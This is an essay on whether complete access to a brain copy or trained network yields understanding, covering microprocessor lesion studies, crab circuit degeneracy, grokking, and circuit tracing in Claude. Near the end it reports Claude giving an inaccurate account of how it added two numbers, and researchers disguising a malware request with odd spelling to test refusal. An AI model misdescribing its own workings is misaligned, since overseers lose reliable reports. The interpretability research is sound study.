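Researchers can write down an artificial network's architecture, objective and learning rule in a few equations and a short program. In a brain, the counterparts would be the innate anatomy, the signals that guide learning and the rules by which synapses change. Someone with a connectome would look at its large-scale layout and recurring wiring patterns, which genes probably specify. They would pay less attention to which individual neurons connect, since learning probably determines much of that.

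A working copy could help with this too. Researchers could watch it learn, then change one of its learning rules and see how that affected what it learned. But Markram expected that the first whole-brain simulations would start at an arbitrary age and skip the years of development before it. They could show how an existing brain changes, but not how it first formed.

Some networks do have short explanations. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a network that Gonçalves and Welchman trained to judge the relative depth of objects from pairs of images, one for each eye. This requires matching points in the two images that show the same part of the scene. The researchers traced the network's weights and found that it relied mainly on negative weights to suppress false matches, and much less on positive weights to find true ones. Training had produced a strategy that surprised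 them, and they could state it in one sentence.

*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives a more extreme example, an artificial network of 5,000 neurons. Such a network has 25 million possible connections, but this one is connected in a way that confines its activity to six dimensions. Six numbers therefore describe its state at any moment, and a table of 36 numbers describes how that state changes. Analyzing the network's spontaneous activity is enough to recover this description. However, the network is linear (its response to two inputs together is the sum of its responses to each), and its connections were chosen to make a short description possible.

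Neither example contradicts Lillicrap and Kording, who expect people to find good models where the relevant part of the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns. The geometry of seeing with two eyes is also regular, unlike facts about balloons. The conjecture is about networks that need to know many unrelated things.

### What the genome can specify

Byrnes is more hopeful about understanding the innate part of the brain. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he argues that the genome has only about 20,000 protein-coding genes with which to specify the brain's basic algorithms and build the rest of the body. He concludes that the innate design probably has between a few hundred and a few thousand functional parts, which researchers could hope to explain one by one. He doesn't set a similar limit on what a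 person learns.

This argument works against the claim that a brain must be incomprehensible because it has so many synapses. It works much less well against Lillicrap and Kording, who use the genome in the same way. They calculate that human DNA contains at most 6 billion bits, and this gives them hope that people can understand the brain's anatomy and learning rules. Like Byrnes, they think that what a brain has learned is probably unreadable.

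A rough calculation shows why the genome can't list a person's synapses individually. It uses Markram's figure of 100 trillion synapses and the roadmap's figures for the number of neurons and how much a person learns.

| Quantity | Assumptions | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome, at most | 3 billion DNA letters at 2 bits each | 6 × 10⁹ |
| Strengths of all synapses | 10¹⁴ synapses at 1 bit each | 10¹⁴ |
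| Wiring diagram | 10¹⁴ synapses, with 37 bits to pick out one of 10¹¹ neurons as the target of each | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| What a person learns in a lifetime | 2 bits per waking second | 1.5 × 10⁹ |

The wiring diagram needs about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. The synapse strengths alone, at one bit each, need about 17,000 times the genome's capacity. The wiring diagram would need about half as many bits if each neuron's targets were limited to a million neighbours, and ten times as many with the 10¹⁵ connections that Sandberg and Bostrom assume in their storage estimates. Either way, it would far exceed what the genome can hold, so genes must encode general rules, such as which types of cell connect to which.

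Some of the rest comes from chance as the brain grows, not from learning, and may not matter to what the brain does. The last row of the table is the psychologist Thomas Landauer's estimate, based on memory experiments, and it is smaller than the genome's upper limit. If he was right, most of the information in the synapses is not knowledge that a person could use. But 1.5 billion bits is roughly the text of 200 long books, far more than anyone could hold in mind as an explanation.

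The genome's limited size also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the innate design. Six billion bits is a lot, although much of it is redundant. Byrnes gets a much smaller number by counting genes, but genes act in combination, and nobody knows how much information the DNA outside them contributes. Short instructions can also have consequences that are hard to foresee. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but nobody has found a short way to judge a position.

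The worm *C. elegans* is a useful check on this argument. Recording whether each possible connection between its 302 neurons exists would take about 91,000 bits, and its genome could hold about 200 million. Its genes could therefore specify the entire wiring diagram, yet nobody can fully explain how the worm's nervous system works. So a limit on a design's size doesn't guarantee that we can explain it. The worm doesn't prove that small designs can be incomprehensible, though, because missing measurements are part of the reason its nervous system remains unexplained.

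### Prediction and intelligibility

If people could build and run a copy of a brain but never find a short explanation of how it works, philosophers would disagree about whether those people understood the brain. *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, by the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2020), argues that neuroscientists face a trade-off, because models that predict more accurately tend to give less understanding. The Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 072 Mazviita Chirimuuta* (2020) describes her account of understanding as "non-factive", meaning that a model can help people understand something without being literally true. For example, physicists treat gas molecules as points with no size to explain why a heated gas pushes harder on its container. The model is false, but a person can follow it. On this account, a perfect copy of a brain might provide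 less understanding than a crude model.

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins are more optimistic about complex models. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), they argue that people find a system intelligible when they understand how its behaviour depends on the factors that cause it. Those factors can include the task that shaped the system and the constraints it learned under, not just individual weights or synapses. Someone who knows how a network would differ if it had learned another task understands something about it, even if they can't read its weights.

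The two positions are closer than they first appear, because Cao and Yamins also require more than accurate prediction. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes an older requirement that also goes beyond prediction, that a model explains a phenomenon only if it represents the underlying mechanism and not just the inputs and outputs. A working emulation would meet this requirement better than any other model. But its user might still have no idea why it behaved as it did, so a model can represent a mechanism faithfully without helping a person understand the mechanism.

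One practical test of understanding is whether someone can tell roughly what a system will do without running it. The Transmitter gives Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the spike as an example of prediction and understanding going together. The model has only four variables, and a student can learn from it why one spike must end before the next begins. Someone who has to run a copied brain to find out what a drug will do gets a useful prediction but can't anticipate the result for the next drug. But this test may be too strict for neuroscience. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) points out that philosophers developed their ideas about intelligibility mainly for physics and similar sciences, which have fundamental theories, whereas neuroscience has many models and no such theory.

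*Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) recommends using large networks trained on brain data to analyse recordings and generate hypotheses, while still using simpler models to work out explanations. A working copy could have the same role as the large networks, provided that there are simpler models to find.

### What to expect from systems already open to inspection

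Researchers can test these ideas without a copied brain, on systems they can already inspect and manipulate completely. If lack of access is the main obstacle to understanding brains, as the case for using a copy as an instrument suggests, people should be able to explain those systems fairly quickly, and further measurements and experiments should help when they get stuck. Years of failure with a fully accessible system would be evidence that better access is not enough. Even then, a copy could still be useful as a cheap place to test drugs.

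If Lillicrap and Kording are right, researchers should be able to explain how a network was trained and how it does narrow, regular tasks. For broader abilities, a program based on any explanation short enough to understand should perform much worse than the network. A programmer could prove them wrong by using such an explanation to write an equally capable program without training it.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies a more hopeful conjecture behind research on trained networks, which it calls the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The conjecture is that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn and that generalise to new cases. This could be true even if Lillicrap and Kording are right about the network as a whole. For example, someone might explain how a network stores and retrieves facts about balloons without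 being able to summarise those facts. But if Chirimuuta is right about the trade-off, the most accurate networks should be among the hardest to explain.

Neuroscientists have tried their methods on a simulated microprocessor, where the correct explanation is already known. Interpretability researchers have spent years examining trained networks in which they can read every weight.

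## Complete access tested on a microprocessor and a crab's nerve circuit

The idea of testing biologists' methods on a machine comes from *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), which imagines how biologists would try to repair a broken radio. They would buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove parts one at a time to see which removals stopped the music. They could then replace a faulty part that looked burnt, but they probably couldn't fix a radio with a tunable part at the wrong setting, because that part would look normal and be connected correctly. A trained repairman could fix either fault. Lazebnik attributed the difference to language. Biologists had nothing for cells comparable to an engineer's circuit diagram, which uses standard symbols and gives the electrical value of each part, so that engineers can recognise an amplifier in a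 device they have never seen and calculate what it should do.

### A processor copied from photographs

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a test of this kind on a more complicated machine, the MOS 6502. This early processor ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console.

A group called Visual6502 had already copied the chip. They dissolved its casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a light microscope and joined 72 images into one picture. Software and people then traced the wires and identified 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches. The images missed a layer with details of another 1,018 transistors, which hold wires at a high voltage until something pulls them low. The group inferred their locations from the rest of the circuit, which required some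 knowledge of how engineers build such chips.

The resulting simulation tracks the voltage on every wire and runs the original games. It is an emulation at the level of transistors by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition. Its builders had to know what a transistor does, but not what each region of the chip was for. The copy works because the chip, unlike Thompson's evolved circuit, uses its transistors only as switches.

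Jonas and Kording treated the console as an animal, and Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three of its behaviours. The chip started each game and ran it for 10 seconds of simulated time. Nobody played, because the simulation was too slow and had no working controls.

Engineering students learn a good explanation of how a processor works. The processor reads an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on or off. An arithmetic unit might then add two numbers held in small stores called registers and put the result in a register or back in memory. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscientists' usual methods would lead towards this explanation if researchers had perfect data.

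### What the wiring, lesions and recordings showed

In the first test, an algorithm for finding cell types in connectomes sorted the transistors around three registers into several groups by their connections. Transistors in one group held stored values and those in two others mostly inverted signals, so the groups reflected differences in function. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not show how the processor carries out an instruction.

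Next they disabled each transistor by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, 186 were necessary for only one, and 1,565 made no difference. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

Each game is a list of instructions stored outside the processor, which runs every list with the same circuits. Disabling a transistor in an adder, for example, might stop only one game because only that game's opening instructions depend on the part of the adder that failed. A fourth game, or a later stage of the same game, might need that transistor too. Someone who knew nothing about processors might wrongly conclude that some of the 186 transistors were specialised for Donkey Kong. *The tale of the neuroscientists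 and the computer* had made a similar point with an imaginary neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She discovers that computers need a video card to display video, but she doesn't learn how any of them works.

Neuroscientists also measure a neuron's tuning by plotting how strongly it fires against some feature of the world. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and plotted each transistor's firing rate against the brightness of the pixel the console had just drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but they knew from the chip's design that none of the five examples they presented was directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because the chip was doing different things at different stages of the game.

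In many brain recordings, any two neurons fire almost independently, although the group is strongly coordinated. Researchers often hope to learn from this pattern how neurons interact. Jonas and Kording found the same pattern in 64 transistors of a microprocessor running Space Invaders. Most pairs had little or no correlation, but a model that treated the transistors as independent was badly wrong about how many would switch at once. Because transistors interact in a very simple way, researchers can infer little about how neurons interact from finding this pattern in a brain.

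Averaging the activity over patches of the chip, much as a brain scanner averages over tissue, produced rhythms that differed between patches. Their mix of frequencies roughly resembled the brain's, which researchers often take as a sign that the brain operates near the boundary between order and disorder. The chip's rhythms were by-products of its computation and revealed little about how information flowed.

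Jonas and Kording then used these averages to look for influences between patches, with a method called Granger causality. It compares two ways of predicting a signal Y:

Y(t) = Σ aₖ Y(t−k) + error

Y(t) = Σ bₖ Y(t−k) + Σ cₖ X(t−k) + error

Granger causality compares two formulas for predicting a signal, Y. The first uses only Y's past, and the second also uses the past of another signal, X. If the second predicts Y better, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y. The version used on the chip also took the other patches into account. It correctly detected that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts about the latest result, and that the registers affect the accumulator, the register where results of arithmetic collect. But while the chip ran Donkey Kong, the method also detected communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and during Pitfall it missed the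 accumulator's influence on the other registers. A researcher without the design could not have told the correct results from the wrong ones.

The last method, dimensionality reduction, used all 3,510 transistors at once. It looks for a few underlying signals that, added together in different proportions, approximate the activity of every part. Jonas and Kording chose six signals because that number gave the results easiest to interpret, and compared the six with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the six followed the chip's clock, which keeps its parts in step, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. These findings were correct, but they don't explain how the chip adds or decodes. Jonas and Kording could name the signals only because they already had the list of 25.

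### Critics of the chip experiment

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between brains and chips "provocative, but misleading", according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. A computer should respond identically each time it meets the same situation, but a brain may not, and a brain has far more redundancy. Jonas and Kording accept that the two are very different, and add that neurons are analogue, have many more inputs than transistors do and work in parallel on a much larger scale.

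However, most of these differences should make the chip easier to study. It has one kind of transistor and no randomness, and an experimenter can control every part. A brain is also harder to study because it has redundancy, so removing a single part may change nothing.

Another difference does count against the experiment. A general-purpose processor uses the same circuits for every program, while many neurons have a fairly fixed job, so removing one neuron can be more informative than removing one transistor. In the fly, Shiu and colleagues could start from a motor neuron known to move the proboscis and look for the cells that drive it. Jonas and Kording themselves mention single neurons in worms and flies whose loss markedly affects behaviour. They are less sure that this holds in larger brains, where researchers who study a single area closely often find cells with very varied responses.

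Critics can also say that Jonas and Kording applied the methods naively, and the two use the word "naïve" themselves. Medical Xpress (2017) acknowledged that they had not tried every method. They recorded the chip only while it was starting games, and their form of dimensionality reduction could find only linear relationships. Neuro4ML, an online neuroscience course, suggests disabling several transistors at once.

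Better experiments could probably have revealed more. If the chip had repeated a single addition, disabling transistors might have identified the adder. Jonas and Kording suggest this, but point out that researchers can rarely make an animal do something that uses only one kind of computation. They also say they could have searched for adders if they had known processors contain them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) emphasizes this point more, arguing that the study had enough data but lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs.

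Engineers who take apart unfamiliar chips do have such a theory. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of research on reverse-engineering hardware, cites methods for finding registers and tracing the flow of data in a chip's wiring list. Engineers can look for registers because they know in advance that chips have them. Neuroscientists have no agreed list of a brain's standard components.

Jonas and Kording showed that several popular neuroscience methods, when applied to a microprocessor, can produce results that look like discoveries about the brain but explain very little about the processor. They did not show that complete access is useless, or that nobody could work out a processor from its wiring. A neuroscientist who finds a tuned neuron or a regional rhythm needs further evidence that it matters to the computation. So does someone studying a perfect copy of a brain, because better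 data would not correct a mistaken interpretation.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) responds to Lazebnik and the chip experiment by calling for a summary of the computation that is both faithful and compact. The simulated chip meets only the first requirement, since it has as many parts as the original. Tuning curves are compact, but those measured from the chip did not accurately describe what its transistors did.

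### A rhythm that many circuits can produce

The stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters is a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles. It is small enough for biologists to study cell by cell, and it keeps producing a rhythm, called the pyloric rhythm, in a dish after they remove it from the animal. In this rhythm, three groups of neurons take turns firing bursts of spikes, always in the order PD, LP, PY.

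Biologists had long known which of these neurons connect to which. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the connection strengths and cell properties had to be set for the rhythm to work. They simplified the circuit to three model neurons connected by seven synapses. One of the three represented both the PD neurons and AB, a pacemaker neuron electrically joined to them.

They then tried every combination of a limited set of values. Four of the synapses could have five different strengths and the other three could have six, from no effect to almost complete control of the receiving cell. There were also five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with a different mixture of ion channels. That made

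5⁴ × 6³ × (5 × 5 × 6) = 20,250,000 circuits.

The simulations took several months on a computer cluster. Prinz and colleagues first looked for circuits whose neurons fired in the right order. They then compared 15 features of each of these circuits' rhythms, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, with recordings from 99 lobsters.

| Result | Circuits | Share of all circuits |
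|---|---|---|
| Neurons fired in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features were also within the lobsters' normal range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The circuits in the last row had very different settings. They included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to the maximum strength the study allowed. The seventh, from LP to PY, was weak in almost all of the circuits. Prinz and colleagues also picked out groups of several hundred circuits whose rhythms differed by less than 10% on every feature. Even within these groups, most synapses varied across the full range.

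Biologists call this degeneracy, meaning that systems with different internal settings produce the same behaviour. The settings still matter, since almost 98% of the combinations failed to produce a normal rhythm. A strong synapse in one place works only with suitable values elsewhere.

Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can show how much real circuits vary. The models allowed a synapse to be absent or enormously strong, and a lobster may never use most of that range. Measurements from living circuits support a more moderate claim about variation. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many important settings differ two- to sixfold between animals. Newer models also show degeneracy. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level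 properties?*, published in May 2026, describes model circuits whose neurons all start and stop firing in the same order. Across these circuits, 7 of the 15 settings still spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

### Why the same output can hide different responses

A system with two settings shows why degeneracy matters to someone copying a brain. Suppose its output is w₁ × w₂. One animal has the settings (1, 6) and another has (2, 3), so both have an output of 6. Now suppose a drug adds 1 to w₁ in each animal:

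- The first animal goes from 1 × 6 = 6 to 2 × 6 = 12.
- The second animal goes from 2 × 3 = 6 to 3 × 3 = 9.

The drug raises the output by exactly w₂, which an output of 6 doesn't determine. If a modeller copied the first animal's behaviour but gave the copy the settings (2, 3), the copy would match the animal perfectly until the first test of the drug, when it would predict 9 instead of 12. A more complicated case of this was the models of the fly's visual system, which did their task almost equally well even though one cell type had opposite preferences in different models.

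One experiment is enough to determine both settings here. If the output rises from 6 to 12, w₂ must be 6 and w₁ must have been 1. A real circuit has many more settings, so one experiment would rarely be enough, but the principle is the same. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* proposes fitting detailed models of the pyloric circuit to its behavior under many conditions, including those that disrupt the rhythm, because disturbances can reveal differences that normal activity hides.

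Averaging measurements from several animals can also give a bad copy. An animal with the settings (6, 1) also has an output of 6, but averaging its settings with the first animal's gives (3.5, 3.5), which has an output of 12.25, about twice that of either animal. Prinz and colleagues point out that averaging treats the differences between animals as experimental noise, when they may be part of how each circuit works.

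### Crabs in acid and heat

If crabs produce similar rhythms with different settings, a large enough disturbance should affect some crabs differently from others. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018) tested this with acid and alkali in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*. They removed the stomatogastric ganglion from each of 15 Jonah crabs and bathed it in salt water at a pH of 7.8. Every 15 minutes they changed the pH by about half a unit, down to an acidic 5.5 or up to an alkaline 10.4.

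The rhythm generally continued from pH 6.1 to 8.8, a roughly 500-fold change in the concentration of hydrogen ions. That surprised the researchers, because pH changes in this range greatly alter the ion channels of other animals. Outside this range, the preparations began to differ. Two had strong rhythms over most of the range, but at pH 10.4 one became slow and weak while the other kept a strong rhythm. At pH 5.5, 14 of the 15 preparations stopped firing, though they usually recovered in normal salt water.

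Haley and colleagues also tested the crab's cardiac ganglion, which makes the heart beat. At pH 5.5 the rhythm deteriorated in only 6 of 15 preparations, but the heart circuit tolerated alkali less well than the stomach circuit did. The two ganglia use almost the same ion-channel genes, so a list of those genes would not have been enough to predict which circuit would fail first.

The researchers say that the differences between crabs are "almost certainly" due to different underlying settings, but this is an inference, because they did not measure those settings in the same animals. The crabs' rhythms also differed from the start, and preparations with a slower rhythm in normal conditions tended to be slower at extreme pH too. *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* (Kushinsky, Morozova and Marder, 2019) reports pyloric rhythms ranging from 0.2 to 1.6 cycles per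 second in 49 living crabs. Some of the differences in how crabs fail might therefore be predictable from careful recordings of their normal activity.

Temperature has similar effects. Jonah crabs live in water between 3°C and 24°C, and its temperature can change by 10°C in a day. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* (Marder, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) explains that as the ganglion warms up, the rhythm gets faster, but each group of neurons keeps its place in the cycle. At even higher temperatures, the rhythm breaks down, or "crashes". *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* found that another crab species kept a regular rhythm over a range of around 30°C, and that the rhythm broke down at both the hot and the cold end. Marder reports that these crashes, like those caused by extreme pH, reveal differences between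 animals that all cope well with smaller disturbances.

A copy that matched a crab's rhythm in ordinary seawater could therefore mispredict the conditions in which the crab's rhythm would fail. Markram's plan to test drugs and mutations on a simulated brain has the same problem, because such tests matter most when the drug or mutation pushes the brain outside its normal range.

### What biologists have explained

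Byrnes cites the crab circuit as a case where modelling has gone slowly, but biologists have explained much of how it works. The AB neuron bursts by itself and, with the PD neurons, inhibits the LP and PY neurons. When the inhibition ends, LP and PY rebound and fire bursts. The circuit can therefore burst repeatedly even though all its chemical synapses are inhibitory.

AB inhibits the other neurons through fast synapses, and PD inhibits them through slow ones. LP fires before PY because it receives mostly fast inhibition and so recovers earlier, while PY receives mostly slow inhibition. When Prinz and colleagues reversed this arrangement in some of their models, PY fired before LP.

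The models agreed with measurements from animals. Circuits with a normal rhythm tended to have the same balance of fast and slow synapses as real ones, and almost all of them needed a weak synapse from LP to PY, which is also weak in the animal. The choice of pacemaker largely determined how long each cycle lasted. These findings hold across hundreds of thousands of different circuits, so the rhythm has a short explanation despite the degeneracy. The variety may even have helped by showing which settings matter. Fitting only one circuit would not have shown that the synapse from LP to PY has to be weak while the other six can vary.

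Even in the models, where Prinz and colleagues knew every setting of every circuit, they could see no obvious reason why those settings produced many of the abnormal rhythms. Some circuits with identical synapses behaved completely differently because their neurons had different ion channels. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that 100 model circuits with similar rhythms tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to the ion channels within their neurons. This makes it harder to build a copy from a connectome, which reveals little about the channels.

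Chemicals released by other neurons change the circuit's pattern, and the same ganglion also controls a slower rhythm that moves the stomach's teeth. That slower rhythm is usually absent in a dissected ganglion, but it unexpectedly appeared in 10 of Haley and colleagues' 15 preparations in alkaline water. Haley and colleagues did not know whether a crab that copes well with one kind of stress copes worse with another. Biologists can explain how crabs in general make the pyloric rhythm, but they can't yet reliably predict which of two healthy crabs will lose it first under stress.

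## What full access to trained neural networks has explained

The developers of a language model already have the kind of access to it that a finished emulation would give neuroscientists. They can read every weight, disable any unit and repeat any run exactly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare their position to a biologist's, because a simple training procedure produces complicated mechanisms, just as the simple principles of evolution produce intricate organisms.

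The comparison with brains has limits. A trained network is easier to explain in one respect, because its developers know what they trained it to do, whereas nobody can state the task for much of the brain. But its units don't come in types, which makes it harder to simplify. Lappalainen and colleagues could simplify their model of the fly by treating all neurons of one type alike. In an artificial network, the units in a layer usually all follow the same rule and differ only in their weights.

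Training adjusts every weight in a neural network directly to reduce one measured error, whereas a brain's innate circuits have to grow from a compact genome and so may follow simpler rules. The innate parts of a brain might therefore be easier to explain, even if people can't explain trained networks.

### A network that adds on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the most complete explanations of a trained network, though a very small one. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, so the answer is 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

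The network soon gave correct answers for the pairs it had been trained on, but not for the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed jump in 2022 and called it grokking, but nobody knew what had changed inside the network.

Tom Lieberum found the first clue to how a network trained on modular addition works when he noticed that activity inside it rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. Neel Nanda then worked out the procedure from the weights, largely by hand. The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds them by adding their angles. On a clock, three hours after 10 is 1, because the count starts again after 12. The network's circle works the same way but has 113 positions.

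For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The procedure has four steps:

1. Convert each input, a and b, into the sine and cosine of its angle, wa or wb.
2. Combine them to get the cosine and sine of the total angle:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. Give each possible answer c a score, which is highest when c is the correct remainder:

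   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

4. Do this for several values of k, add up the scores and choose the answer with the highest total.

For 50 + 80 with k = 14, each step around the circle is 44.6 degrees. Ignoring complete turns, 50 is at 70.1 degrees and 80 is at 328.1 degrees. Their cosines are 0.341 and 0.849, and their sines are 0.940 and −0.528. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.79 and a sine of 0.62, so the resulting angle is 38.2 degrees. The number 17 is also at 38.2 degrees, so it gets the maximum score of 1.

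But 25 is only 3.2 degrees away from 17 on this circle and scores 0.998, so a small error could lead to the wrong answer. The network solves this problem by using five values of k. If all five count equally, the scores are:

| k | Score for 17 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the network. They found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single k. Replacing those neurons' activity with the formulas raised the network's error by only 3% and didn't affect its accuracy. Removing any one of the five waves from the output badly hurt performance, while removing everything except the five cut the error by 70%. A weighted sum of five cosines did the task better than the network's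 own output, with about a fifth of the error.

The explanation also accounted for the sudden jump in accuracy. The team measured how much the network relied on the five waves during training and found that it first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the circular method between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes. Its accuracy on pairs outside the training set jumped only afterwards, as a pressure towards small weights removed what it had memorised.

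Nanda and colleagues knew the task, which was perfectly regular, and the network did nothing else. They acknowledge that larger models use more circuits for much harder tasks, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work.

### Other procedures for the same sum

Later the same year, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on the same kind of sum, using 59 numbers instead of 113. Some networks used the method Nanda had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Others also arranged the numbers in circles but used a different procedure, the Pizza.

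A Pizza network places the two input numbers on a circle and finds the point halfway between them. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4 o'clock. The halfway point of each pair lies on the line from 2 to 8. Pairs with a different total lie on a different line, so the network can get the answer by detecting which line is nearest the halfway point. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 11 and 5, because their halfway point is at the centre, where all the lines cross. The networks compensate by combining several circles with the numbers in different orders.

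The Pizza's score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor is small when a and b are nearly opposite each other, so the formula predicts which sums will be difficult for a Pizza network. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its output, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

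Small design changes determined which procedure a network learned. The Clock has to multiply its inputs together, and a transformer can do this with attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in its input. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers of neurons can calculate easily. Networks that relied more on attention were more likely to learn the Clock than the Pizza. Both procedures gave perfect answers, so a person looking only at the answers could not have told them apart. Degeneracy causes the same problem for anyone copying a crab's circuit.

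Most of the networks used neither procedure in a recognisable form. Among networks that got every sum right, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in clean circles. The rest arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks for future study.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same abstract algorithm in different ways. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), published three years after Nanda's explanation, explains mathematically how two-layer networks do modular addition and why training turns random starting weights into waves. It attributes the waves to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which training amplifies features that happened to start out well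 placed.

### Tracing an answer through a language model

A language model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one typically responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons. Anthropic's method for dealing with this, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*, produces a diagram called an attribution graph for one answer to one prompt:

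1. Researchers train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's layers of neurons. It uses units called features, and training keeps most of them inactive at any moment. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the researchers used 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for each word or word fragment.
2. They label a feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it, such as passages about Texas.
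3. They run the model on a prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, which is its activity multiplied by the strength of the connection. They keep the model's own attention patterns fixed, and add "error nodes" for any activity that the features fail to reproduce.
4. They remove the features and connections that had little influence on the answer, and group similar features by hand. Removing 90% of the features typically loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained.
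5. They suppress or activate groups of features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues used the method on the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completed with "Austin". Claude could have memorised the answer or worked it out in two steps. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a weaker direct path from Dallas to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

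The method also showed how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the total at about 92, while another uses a memorised table to find that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. A system's own account of its workings can therefore be wrong, which would matter to anyone hoping to understand a copied person by asking them.

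Ameisen and colleagues compare this with the work of Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found patterns consistent with the Clock in how language models represent numbers. Ameisen's team regards its own features as high- and low-precision versions of the same method. Researchers may therefore have learned something about large networks from the small ones, although some of the important features in Claude don't fit a wave-based description.

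### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They published the successes, and warn that even these captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems they examined, but can't tell whether Claude didn't plan a rhyme in the others or the method missed it.

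Some failures come from parts of the model that the method leaves out. Because the method treats attention patterns as given, it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options. The graph showed that Claude picked option B because a feature marked B as correct, but not how Claude identified 1945 as the right year. They also disguised a request for password-stealing software with odd spelling and capital letters, and Claude refused it. Almost everything in the relevant part of the graph was an error node, so they couldn't trace the reason for the refusal.

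The features are also an imperfect copy of the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a smaller, 18-layer model by replacing its layers of neurons with 10 million features. The altered model's most likely next word or word fragment matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. They had left out easy cases, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary text. Even a perfect match would not prove that the features worked the same way as the neurons. When the researchers disturbed both versions, the effects diverged more with each layer. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the replacement might be a simulation of the model rather than an emulation.

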